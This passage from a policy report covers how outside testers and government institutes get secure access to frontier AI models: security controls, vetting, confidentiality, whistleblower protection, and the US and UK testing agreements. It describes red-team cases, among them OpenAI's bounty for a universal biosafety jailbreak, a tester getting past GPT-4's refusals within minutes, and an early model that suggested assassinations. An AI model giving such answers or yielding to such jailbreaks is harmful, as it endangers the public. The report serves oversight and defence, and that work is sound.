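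The developer next assesses the organisation's security. Hurel and colleagues want to make this step mandatory but don't specify what the assessment should cover. A useful one would establish who can log in, where transcripts are stored, how quickly a departing employee loses access, and who would respond to a breach.

A developer can partly check an evaluation organisation's security through outside audits. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls, and in the "type 2" version it also checks whether they worked over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a system for managing information-security risks, which auditors check each year. Neither is specific to AI testing, so a developer would still have to ask, for example, whether the organisation stores a helpful-only model's answers separately from its ordinary files.

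The table has no control for subcontractors, which is a serious gap if outsiders did reach Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. A developer can require the organisation to name every subcontractor, wait for approval, and hold each one to the same terms.

The contract also has to reconcile some of the controls with the needs of the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging during the evaluation. But a careful tester needs a complete archive of prompts and answers, which is also what someone copying the model would want. METR could correct its results for GPT-5.4 only because its reviewers could go back over individual runs. A workable clause would let the organisation keep transcripts for scoring and review, forbid it to train any model on them, and set a date for deleting them.

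Another clause covers urgent findings. Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours, but let the parties choose the number. If the organisation's biologists need two days to check whether a set of instructions would work, a 24-hour deadline will produce false alarms unless the contract lets them give a provisional warning.

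### During the test

Each team member gets a personal account that gives access only to the agreed model. They log in with a hardware security key, a small device that responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse.

Much of the testing runs overnight with nobody present, and a script can't press a hardware key. It uses a digital token instead, which usually works for whoever holds it. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that other businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data, looking mainly for more passwords and access keys. Even strong protection on the businesses' own employee logins couldn't stop someone who held a trusted supplier's tokens.

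An evaluation organisation is a trusted outsider. The developer can limit the damage from a breach there by issuing access tokens that expire within hours and work only from the organisation's network and only for the model under test.

Logs help the developer notice a stolen token, but they can also expose the tester's questions. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing sessions to prevent theft. However, the EU's Code of Practice bars developers that have signed it from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluator's express permission.

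The two sides can partly resolve this by logging the account, time, location and volume of each request but not its text. The log would show a login from an unfamiliar country, or ten times as many requests as the test plan called for. The organisation would still have to monitor its own staff, because the log wouldn't show that a dishonest employee had stayed within the plan and copied the model's answers.

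The organisation also has to protect the transcripts. In a biology test of a helpful-only model, the worst answers may be dangerous, so leaked transcripts could do harm even if the model stays secure. Hurel and colleagues want testers to have written policies on how they store and transmit transcripts and how long they keep them. The organisation could reasonably go further and restrict the most dangerous answers to the two or three specialists who score them.

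### After the test

When the four weeks end, the developer should cut off every account. Staff who do this by hand will occasionally miss one. If an organisation runs ten tests a year with six accounts each, and staff have a 98% chance of closing each account, there is about a 70% chance that at least one stays open (1 − 0.98^60). Automatic expiry is safer because access ends unless someone renews it.

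A second check is a search for dormant accounts, which should include anything without an expiry date, such as tokens in old scripts, guest access to shared documents and membership of a joint chat channel. Hurel and colleagues list this search among the contractual controls, but somebody has to run it, and the developer is better placed to do that because it can see every account on its own systems.

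The organisation then destroys the data. Deleting a folder may leave copies in backups and on laptops. To deal with these, the organisation can encrypt everything from the test with a single key and destroy that key at the end, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Anything that an employee decrypted and saved elsewhere stays readable. The developer receives a statement that the data is gone but can't fully verify it.

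Complete destruction also means that nobody can check the original runs if the developer later disputes a finding or the organisation discovers an error in its scoring. The developer could instead store an encrypted archive to which only the organisation has the key. Neither side could then read the transcripts without the other, though the organisation would depend on the developer not to delete them.

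### What the written standards require

When Hurel and colleagues published their report in May 2026, no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to advanced models. Two rows of the report's table list developing such a standard as a control. Several existing documents cover parts of the subject.

The EU's AI Act binds developers, but it doesn't set security rules for the organisations they hire. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act, but can show that it does in another way.

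Signatories to the Code promise to use "adequately qualified" independent evaluators. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk it is testing for and experience of testing models. It must also have appropriate information security and agree to keep commercial secrets if it needs to see them. The Code does not directly bind the evaluator. It has to meet these conditions only because a signatory cannot otherwise count its work.

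The word "appropriate" leaves the security condition very open. The chapter doesn't name a certificate or a minimum set of controls, so a developer could accept a two-page policy or insist on a full audit. The Code is similarly vague about what the evaluator gets in return. It mentions access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards, where appropriate, but Hurel and colleagues point out that it never defines appropriate access.

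The Code allows a developer that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator to go ahead without one, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The more strictly the developer interprets "appropriate" security, the fewer organisations qualify and the easier it becomes to use this exception. There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately used a strict interpretation to avoid outside evaluation, but a published minimum standard would make that harder.

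EU officials have been more specific about their own powers. In comments on a draft EU text, the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that the Commission's access would include model weights, the infrastructure hosting them, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation and welcomed the draft. Private evaluators working under the Code have no comparable list.

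American state law has begun to require outside reviews as well. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Both duties fall on the developer, and neither covers how well the third parties protect a model.

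The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, published AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluation. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, testers need at least the freedom to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work.

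The conditions in that summary protect the tester from the developer, and none concerns the tester's own security. Most of Hurel and colleagues' controls protect the developer from the tester. The two documents are compatible, and a developer and a tester could attach both to one contract, though no law requires either. Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and George Balston worked on both, as co-writers of AEF-1 and members of the RUSI taskforce.

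In a short passage on "security readiness" in its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says testers should follow strict rules for handling data, sign confidentiality agreements and maintain strong access controls. The Forum presents these as measures its members use or are considering, and stresses that prescribed standards don't yet exist. It doesn't explain what would count as proof of readiness, so each developer can set its own requirements, and an organisation that has satisfied one developer may have to prove its readiness again to the next.

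### Several clients, one tester

The measures in METR's note on confidential information, such as access reviews and yearly audits, closely match the controls Hurel and colleagues recommend against stolen logins and forgotten accounts. The note is METR's own account of its practice, so a developer would learn more from the auditors' reports. METR has good reason not to publish every detail of its defences, since that would help an attacker.

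Organisations like METR also have to keep one client's secrets from another. METR examined Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents in March 2026, then investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July and August. Irregular has tested models from both companies. An evaluator who has seen one company's methods could accidentally reveal something about them to a rival, perhaps by asking an unusually well-informed question.

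An evaluation organisation can fairly easily set up separate accounts and storage for each client, but assigning separate staff is harder. Apollo Research has assigned six people to its work at OpenAI. An organisation with only six researchers couldn't form a second team of that size, so it would have to turn down a second client or let the same people work for both.

Hurel and colleagues' table includes "IP non-compete clauses", which could make this worse. A narrow clause would stop an evaluator from using one developer's secrets in work for another. A broad clause that barred evaluators from working with competitors would remove experienced people from a field that has few of them, and would leave each developer with testers who had never had inside access to another company's models.

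### The cost to small testers

Large organisations can spread the cost of security over many tests. If an annual audit, equipment and a part-time security specialist cost $150,000 a year, an organisation that runs 30 tests a year pays $5,000 per test, while a university group that runs one pays the full amount. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warns that outside evaluators already have trouble getting access and that rising security requirements will make it harder.

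Strict requirements favour organisations that can afford security, which are not always the ones with the best ideas for tests. They may also concentrate the risk. If only three organisations qualify, each will hold secrets from several developers, and a thief who breaks into one could get all those developers' secrets.

A leak from a small laboratory does as much damage as a leak from a large one, so developers can't waive security controls for academics. It is more promising to reduce what a small tester has to protect, or to have someone else protect it.

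With tiered requirements, the security a tester needs depends on what it receives. A group that only prompts a model with its safeguards on might need hardware keys, a retention policy and automatic expiry, but no full audit. The tiers shouldn't follow Charnock and colleagues' access levels too closely, because a system based only on depth of access would put a helpful-only model, one of the most dangerous versions, in AL1, the lowest level, with the lightest controls.

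In a hosted environment, the tester works on machines that the developer or a third party runs and secures. A university group could then study a model's activations without building its own secure facilities. The disadvantage is that the host controls the test conditions.

Adan and colleagues provide some evidence about that loss of control, drawn from documents from 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers designed new tests for fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access behind it had at most partial independence.

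That finding is partly built into the study's definitions. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence, so a group that relies on someone else's machines could hardly be rated fully independent. The projects were also short of resources in general, rather than shut out by security rules. The study is still useful for designing a hosted environment because it identifies the terms that matter. Testers need to choose their own questions, repeat tests without permission, and know that the host can't withdraw access after an unwelcome result.

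A facility shared by several evaluators and not run by any developer could meet those terms more easily, because it would need only one security team and one audit. It would also be an attractive target for attackers, and developers would have to trust it with their models, though an enclave could reduce the trust required.

Shared approval would also save effort. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper, proposes an EU body to vet, approve and periodically review evaluators. If developers accepted its decisions, a small organisation could go through one assessment instead of five. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests standard contract templates because drafting each agreement from scratch takes time that small groups and their lawyers may not have.

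The EU Code asks developers to give external evaluators free access to a model, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), but free access doesn't cover the cost of protecting the model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and make the first contribution. The fund could pay for a small group's audit and hardware without making the group dependent on the company whose model it tests. The money would still come from the industry, so people outside the industry would need to decide who receives it.

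## How are individual testers vetted and bound?

A developer can ask an evaluation organisation for its audit reports, but an individual tester, such as a biologist working alone from home, has none to provide. The developer has to decide whether to trust the person, and then relies mostly on a confidentiality agreement and any limits it puts on the tester's account.

### How people become testers

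Some testers join because the developer already knows them. Nathan Labenz, whose start-up Waymark was an OpenAI customer, got early access in August 2022 to the model later named GPT-4. In a podcast conversation posted by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he recalls asking whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join, after which staff invited him to the red team's Slack channel. Invitations are quick, but they favour people with contacts at the company. The Financial Times (2023) reported that Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester of GPT-4.

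The following year OpenAI (2023) opened its Red Teaming Network to applicants. It wanted a standing list of experts in fields from chemistry to child safety, so it would not have to find new people before every launch. Members don't need experience with AI, and OpenAI chooses among them for each project. Some may contribute only five hours a year. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, though OpenAI said it might reopen them.

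In a restricted bounty, the developer chooses which outsiders may take part and pays for finding a specified weakness. In April 2026 OpenAI invited biology red-teamers from a trusted list to attack GPT-5.5, and it also accepted applications. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private program, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. Applicants need an existing ChatGPT account, which suggests that they test the product customers use rather than an unreleased version.

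Other testers work for a firm the developer has hired, as the worker in the Mythos Preview case reportedly did. The firm usually picks the testers and writes their contracts. Unless the developer insists on approving each tester, it may know little more about them than the name on the account.

### What OpenAI checks and what testers sign

The table compares two OpenAI testing programs with Daybreak Blue, a program that gives approved customers more help with cybersecurity work. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's public descriptions of the program don't mention the term, though OpenAI may still check it or put it in the contract.

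| Term | Red Teaming Network | Bio Bounty | Daybreak Blue, for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Not stated | Name and ChatGPT account | Government ID, minimum age of 18, hardware security key |
| Expertise | Demonstrated in a relevant field | Applicant describes experience | Ability to strengthen cybersecurity |
| Affiliation | Not stated | Applicant gives it | OpenAI may ask about it |
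| Country | Worldwide; OpenAI wants a geographic mix | Not stated | Some regions excluded |
| Conflicts of interest | None allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Confidentiality agreement | Yes, sometimes indefinite | Yes | Not stated |
| Sharing prompts and outputs | Not stated | Confidential | Not stated; no sharing of access |
| Deletion of data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | For time spent; rate not stated | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; smaller awards possible | Not stated; user needs a paid plan |
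| Duration | Varies by project | Continuing | While the account remains eligible |

OpenAI publishes stricter identity checks for its cybersecurity customers than for its red-teamers. It may still vet red-teamers in private, since the bounty's list of trusted biologists implies some earlier check. But a biologist thinking of applying can't tell whether OpenAI will look into their nationality, criminal record or funding.

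OpenAI doesn't define "no conflicts of interest" in its criteria for the Red Teaming Network. A strict reading could exclude anyone who advises a competitor, and the best specialists often advise several companies. It would be more useful to ask applicants to declare their clients and investments, and then keep them off projects where those create a conflict. A chemist who consults for Google could still help OpenAI test a model that is already public.

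The agreements also differ in how much they keep secret. Joining OpenAI's Red Teaming Network doesn't stop people from publishing their own research, but the company warns that projects may remain confidential indefinitely. In the April terms for its biology bounty, OpenAI made all prompts, model replies, findings and communications confidential. A participant who thought OpenAI had underestimated a weakness therefore couldn't publish their emails with the company disputing it.

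A working jailbreak has to stay secret until OpenAI fixes the weakness. That calls for a deletion rule as well as a confidentiality agreement, because the agreement would not bind a thief who stole the prompt from a participant's laptop after the test. Neither of OpenAI's two testing programs has a public deletion rule.

Pay affects who takes part. The Red Teaming Network pays members for their time even if they find nothing, while the bounty pays for success. If a specialist has a 2% chance of winning $50,000 and would need 50 hours to try, the expected payment is $1,000, or $20 an hour, which is poor pay for a biologist with other work. If nobody wins, OpenAI can't easily tell whether the safeguards were strong or few skilled people made a serious attempt. Recording the hours each participant spent would help it tell which.

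### Trusted Access for Cyber

A request to find weaknesses in a program could come from its owner or from an attacker. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it used automated classifiers to look for suspicious cyber activity and expected them to interfere with some legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial in which people could get more help by showing who they were and why they could be trusted.

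The program is now called Daybreak. OpenAI added two levels, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). With Blue, some models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red is for advanced security assessments and specialised cyber models, and individuals can't apply for it directly. According to OpenAI's help page on the program, an organisation needs further approval for the strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, and can use it through the API only from network addresses it has registered.

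Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an individual who wants Blue must show a government ID and pass the kind of identity check banks use. They also need a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device. Biometric Update gave 1 September as the deadline for existing users to comply, but OpenAI's troubleshooting guide now gives 1 October. Someone who later turns off the extra account security can lose access and have to verify their identity again. Support staff can't overrule a failed verification or tell the applicant which check they failed.

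Identity checks can fail too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It hasn't said how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have rejected. The case shows why a developer should be able to withdraw approval from a whole group of accounts quickly.

Daybreak customers use the model to test other systems, not to evaluate the model itself. A hospital's security team, for example, might use it to look for flaws in the hospital's patient database. Customers owe OpenAI no report on the model, but they may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to clients. OpenAI's usage policies and terms bind them, and OpenAI mentions no separate confidentiality agreement.

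An outside tester would instead ask how much the same model could help a criminal attack the hospital. The tester might need an unreleased version, with more of its safeguards removed, and the developer's permission to make harmful requests, none of which Daybreak approval provides by default. A developer could borrow Daybreak's login rules for its testers but would still have to judge their competence separately, because a passport and a hardware key don't show that someone can design a sound experiment.

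### A red-teamer goes to the board

A tester can pass every check and then become alarmed, as Labenz did. He published his account in November 2023, more than a year after he first used the model and days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

Nathan Labenz writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the red team had about 30 members, only half of them active. He took no pay, though he had heard that others got $100 an hour, and says he worked 80 hours a week for two months. The version he first received would now count as a helpful-only model. When he played an extremist who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating particular people.

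Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests. Labenz got around the refusals within minutes, without any advanced technique. He thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release because it wasn't capable of catastrophic harm, but he worried that the next model would be much more powerful and no better controlled. When he asked what conditions a model had to meet before release, and what OpenAI would do if it couldn't control a later model, staff said they couldn't tell him.

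Labenz warned them that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. One friend put him in touch with a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but hadn't used it. She promised to look into his concerns.

Another red-teamer told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations. The staff who ran the project called Labenz and removed him for talking to people outside the company. The board member later wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

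This is Labenz's account. He hasn't named the board member, and he told 80,000 Hours' listeners that retelling the story so often might have distorted his memory of the meeting. He also said that when he wrote to OpenAI that keeping red-teamers so poorly informed might radicalise some of them, staff later replied that they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

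Labenz, a tester, went to OpenAI's board, but by his own account he had also described an unreleased model to friends outside the company, which fits the reason he says OpenAI gave for punishing him. Nearly any confidentiality agreement would forbid telling friends, whereas a board member is responsible for overseeing the company and could hardly count as an outsider. If he had gone straight to the board, it would be clearer whether OpenAI punished him for doing so. He needed his friends partly because OpenAI had given testers no obvious way to reach anyone above the project's staff.

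Later events supported OpenAI on some points. It launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and Labenz found its safeguards far better than those he had tested. He concluded that OpenAI did have a plan and that he had seen its safety work at an early stage. Testers will often see a dangerous version of a model but not the work meant to make it safe. A short briefing on that work might have answered most of Labenz's questions without revealing how OpenAI trained the model.

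Labenz was less satisfied with how OpenAI handled one of his reports, about a prompt that asked the model to trick someone into giving up personal information. The prompt worked on each version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, more than a year later. Turbo refused the original wording but complied with a subtler one. Labenz grants that OpenAI may have had a decent argument for prioritizing other work. Red-teamers can report a flaw but usually can't make the developer fix it.

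### What may a bound tester do with an alarming finding?

For a tester who finds a serious problem, the safest step under almost any agreement is to tell the staff who run the program. Those staff may have a reason to play down the finding, particularly if a launch date is near. A better agreement would name a second contact, such as the board's safety committee, and set a deadline for a reply. It could still forbid publishing jailbreaks, but it would let testers discuss the problem with a lawyer and confidentially report a serious danger to a named public authority.

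OpenAI's public descriptions of its two testing programs don't mention a second contact for testers' concerns. The contracts may provide one, but a tester should be able to find out before signing. OpenAI would have to handle some false alarms. If five of a program's 100 testers took a concern to the second contact each year, and each concern took two days to handle, the work would total ten working days a year. That is a small burden compared with having one frightened tester take the story to friends or journalists.

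Removing a tester can also be legitimate. If a tester has given an outsider the details of an unreleased model, the developer can't rely on that tester to protect the next one. But the staff who decide on the removal may be the ones whose work the tester has criticised, as apparently happened to Labenz. Someone outside the project could review each removal, and OpenAI could keep investigating the tester's finding after the tester has left.

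### Safe harbour

Researchers who test public models without an invitation can lose their accounts for doing careful work, because a developer's terms of use may forbid the harmful prompts that a safety test requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend accounts. Both would cover people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

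The second promise is harder to keep because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. They argued that a developer's own access program is a poor substitute because the company can favour researchers whose conclusions it expects to like.

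Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators of models already on the market. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering the public. OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older one for security flaws, but a bounty covers only the problems the company has chosen to pay for.

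None of these promises would have helped Labenz much, because OpenAI objected to whom he told. He had permission to attack the model, and OpenAI neither sued him nor complained about his prompts. A safe harbour for testers of unreleased models would therefore have to protect certain conversations as well as certain experiments, and specify whom a tester may speak to without losing access.

### Do whistleblower laws cover outside testers?

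California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some people who report dangers from advanced AI. It bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and from using a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, according to the text published by FindLaw.

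SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Other employees can report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower statute, but SB 53 doesn't protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

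Outside testers are in a much weaker position. LawAI, a legal research group, concludes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the law leaves out contractors and doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation. LawAI considers this a serious gap because developers often hire contractors for red teaming.

An earlier version of California's AI safety bill protected contractors as well as employees for whistleblowing, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final amendment restricted the protection to company employees, as reported in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law also leaves out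 consultants and external auditors.

Some contractors might still win in court. LawAI thinks a person who works full time for one developer on a long contract could argue that they are really an employee. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review note that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers, and they advise developers to make sure their contractors' practices comply as well. Claiming employee status might help a contract worker who works in a developer's office all year, but it would do little for a biologist who spends five hours a year on red teaming.

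Suppose a safety employee and a freelance red-teamer both find the same route to a biological weapon, report it to the Attorney General, and lose their positions. Under SB 53, the employee can sue and ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. SB 53 gives the freelancer none of these rights, and the developer could enforce a confidentiality agreement against the freelancer that it could not enforce against the employee.

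Federal law gives testers limited protection for reporting what they find. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, anyone may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act protects contractors from liability for the disclosure, but it doesn't require a developer to restore their access. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, and many alarming test results would be of that kind.

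Labenz would probably have had no protection under SB 53 if the law had existed in 2022. He was an unpaid outsider, and he feared a future model more than the one he was testing, so he would have struggled to describe a specific danger. The law does give testers an indirect route, which is to report a catastrophic risk to an employee whose job is to assess such risks. That employee may take it to the Attorney General with full protection, but the tester depends on the employee being willing to do so.

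## On what terms do government institutes test models?

Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking that few other testers have, but in the United States and Britain they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The European Union has given the European Commission the power to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

### The American agreements

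The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that all five major American developers now take part, but its count excludes Meta.

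Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST doesn't say how many took place before release.

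Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part in the tests. For example, a nuclear specialist at the Department of Energy can judge an answer that a computer scientist at CAISI could not. These evaluators give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which CAISI convenes. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health.

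The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where only people with the right security clearance may see the questions and results. NIST says the agreements are written flexibly enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. That flexibility may let CAISI request a new kind of test without negotiating a new contract, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell what a developer has promised.

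NIST's announcement describes the agreements but doesn't reproduce them. It omits how long CAISI gets with a model, whether it may fine-tune the model, where the model runs during a classified test, how long CAISI keeps its records, and whether a developer can refuse a particular test. Even this outline made some officials uncomfortable, and the White House told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

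CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to grant that standing, but none had passed by May. A later administration could therefore close the centre or change its purpose without Congress's approval.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a separate arrangement for models with strong hacking abilities. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified test of what models can do in a cyberattack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

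A developer can volunteer a covered model to the government for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". Thirty days include 20 to 22 weekdays, so a test that used them all would just meet the minimum time Charnock and colleagues set for AL1, their lowest access level. In a commentary on the order, RUSI asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was simply the period the parties could agree on.

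The order subjects this access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It also bars using any of this to require a licence or approval for new models.

Officials put the details in a voluntary framework, which they finished by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not published it as of 10 September. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* reports that a White House official told Axios the government wouldn't necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. Only developers and researchers who need the criteria for covered models will receive them.

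Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. According to tportal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they had not seen the framework's details before a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if officials changed the text after receiving the comments.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on insider risk and nondisclosure. Publishing those rules would let evaluation organisations copy any good ones and outside specialists point out any weak ones.

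The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

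### Who receives the developer's secrets?

A developer that signs an agreement with a government body can't be sure who will run that body a year later. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director of CAISI in April 2026 after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

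In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

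By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The centre had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

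Cairncross, who had put the June order into practice, then lost his own post, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. On 25 November the White House announced it would place its cyber policy teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports. The White House gave no completion date.

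Some critics fear that political officials will alter or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, officials elsewhere may now receive secrets that a developer agreed to share with a Commerce Department office. An agreement could prevent this by naming the offices that may see the material and requiring the developer's consent to add another.

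### UK AISI's access

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests unreleased models on a voluntary basis. In 2025, the British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that are not legally binding. The memoranda deal mainly with using AI in the economy and public services, and mention work with the institute only in general terms.

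In its job advertisements, the institute has required new staff to pass the government's baseline check, which covers identity, employment history and criminal record. It has also strongly preferred people who could get counter-terrorism clearance, with higher levels for some posts. These checks are more demanding than any OpenAI has described for its red-teamers, but a clearance mainly shows that someone is unlikely to betray secrets and doesn't stop a trustworthy person from exposing them by accident.

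British government bodies classify material as official, secret or top secret, and the level determines which computers may hold it and who may read it. The institute has to protect both its own questions and a model's answers. A question containing intelligence about a foreign weapons programme would need far stricter storage than an ordinary coding test. The institute couldn't simply send that question to a developer's API, because the text would leave the government's systems.

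Secure enclaves may eventually help with this. UK AISI tried one with OpenMined and Anthropic, and CAISI began working with OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. But a government would first have to approve the enclave for secret material.

### When Washington wants to go first

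In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, relaying Politico, quotes a senior American official calling this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

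Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had twice declined to submit a model for testing within a month. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute was also evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The request showed that another government can interrupt British testing of American models, but it didn't end that testing.

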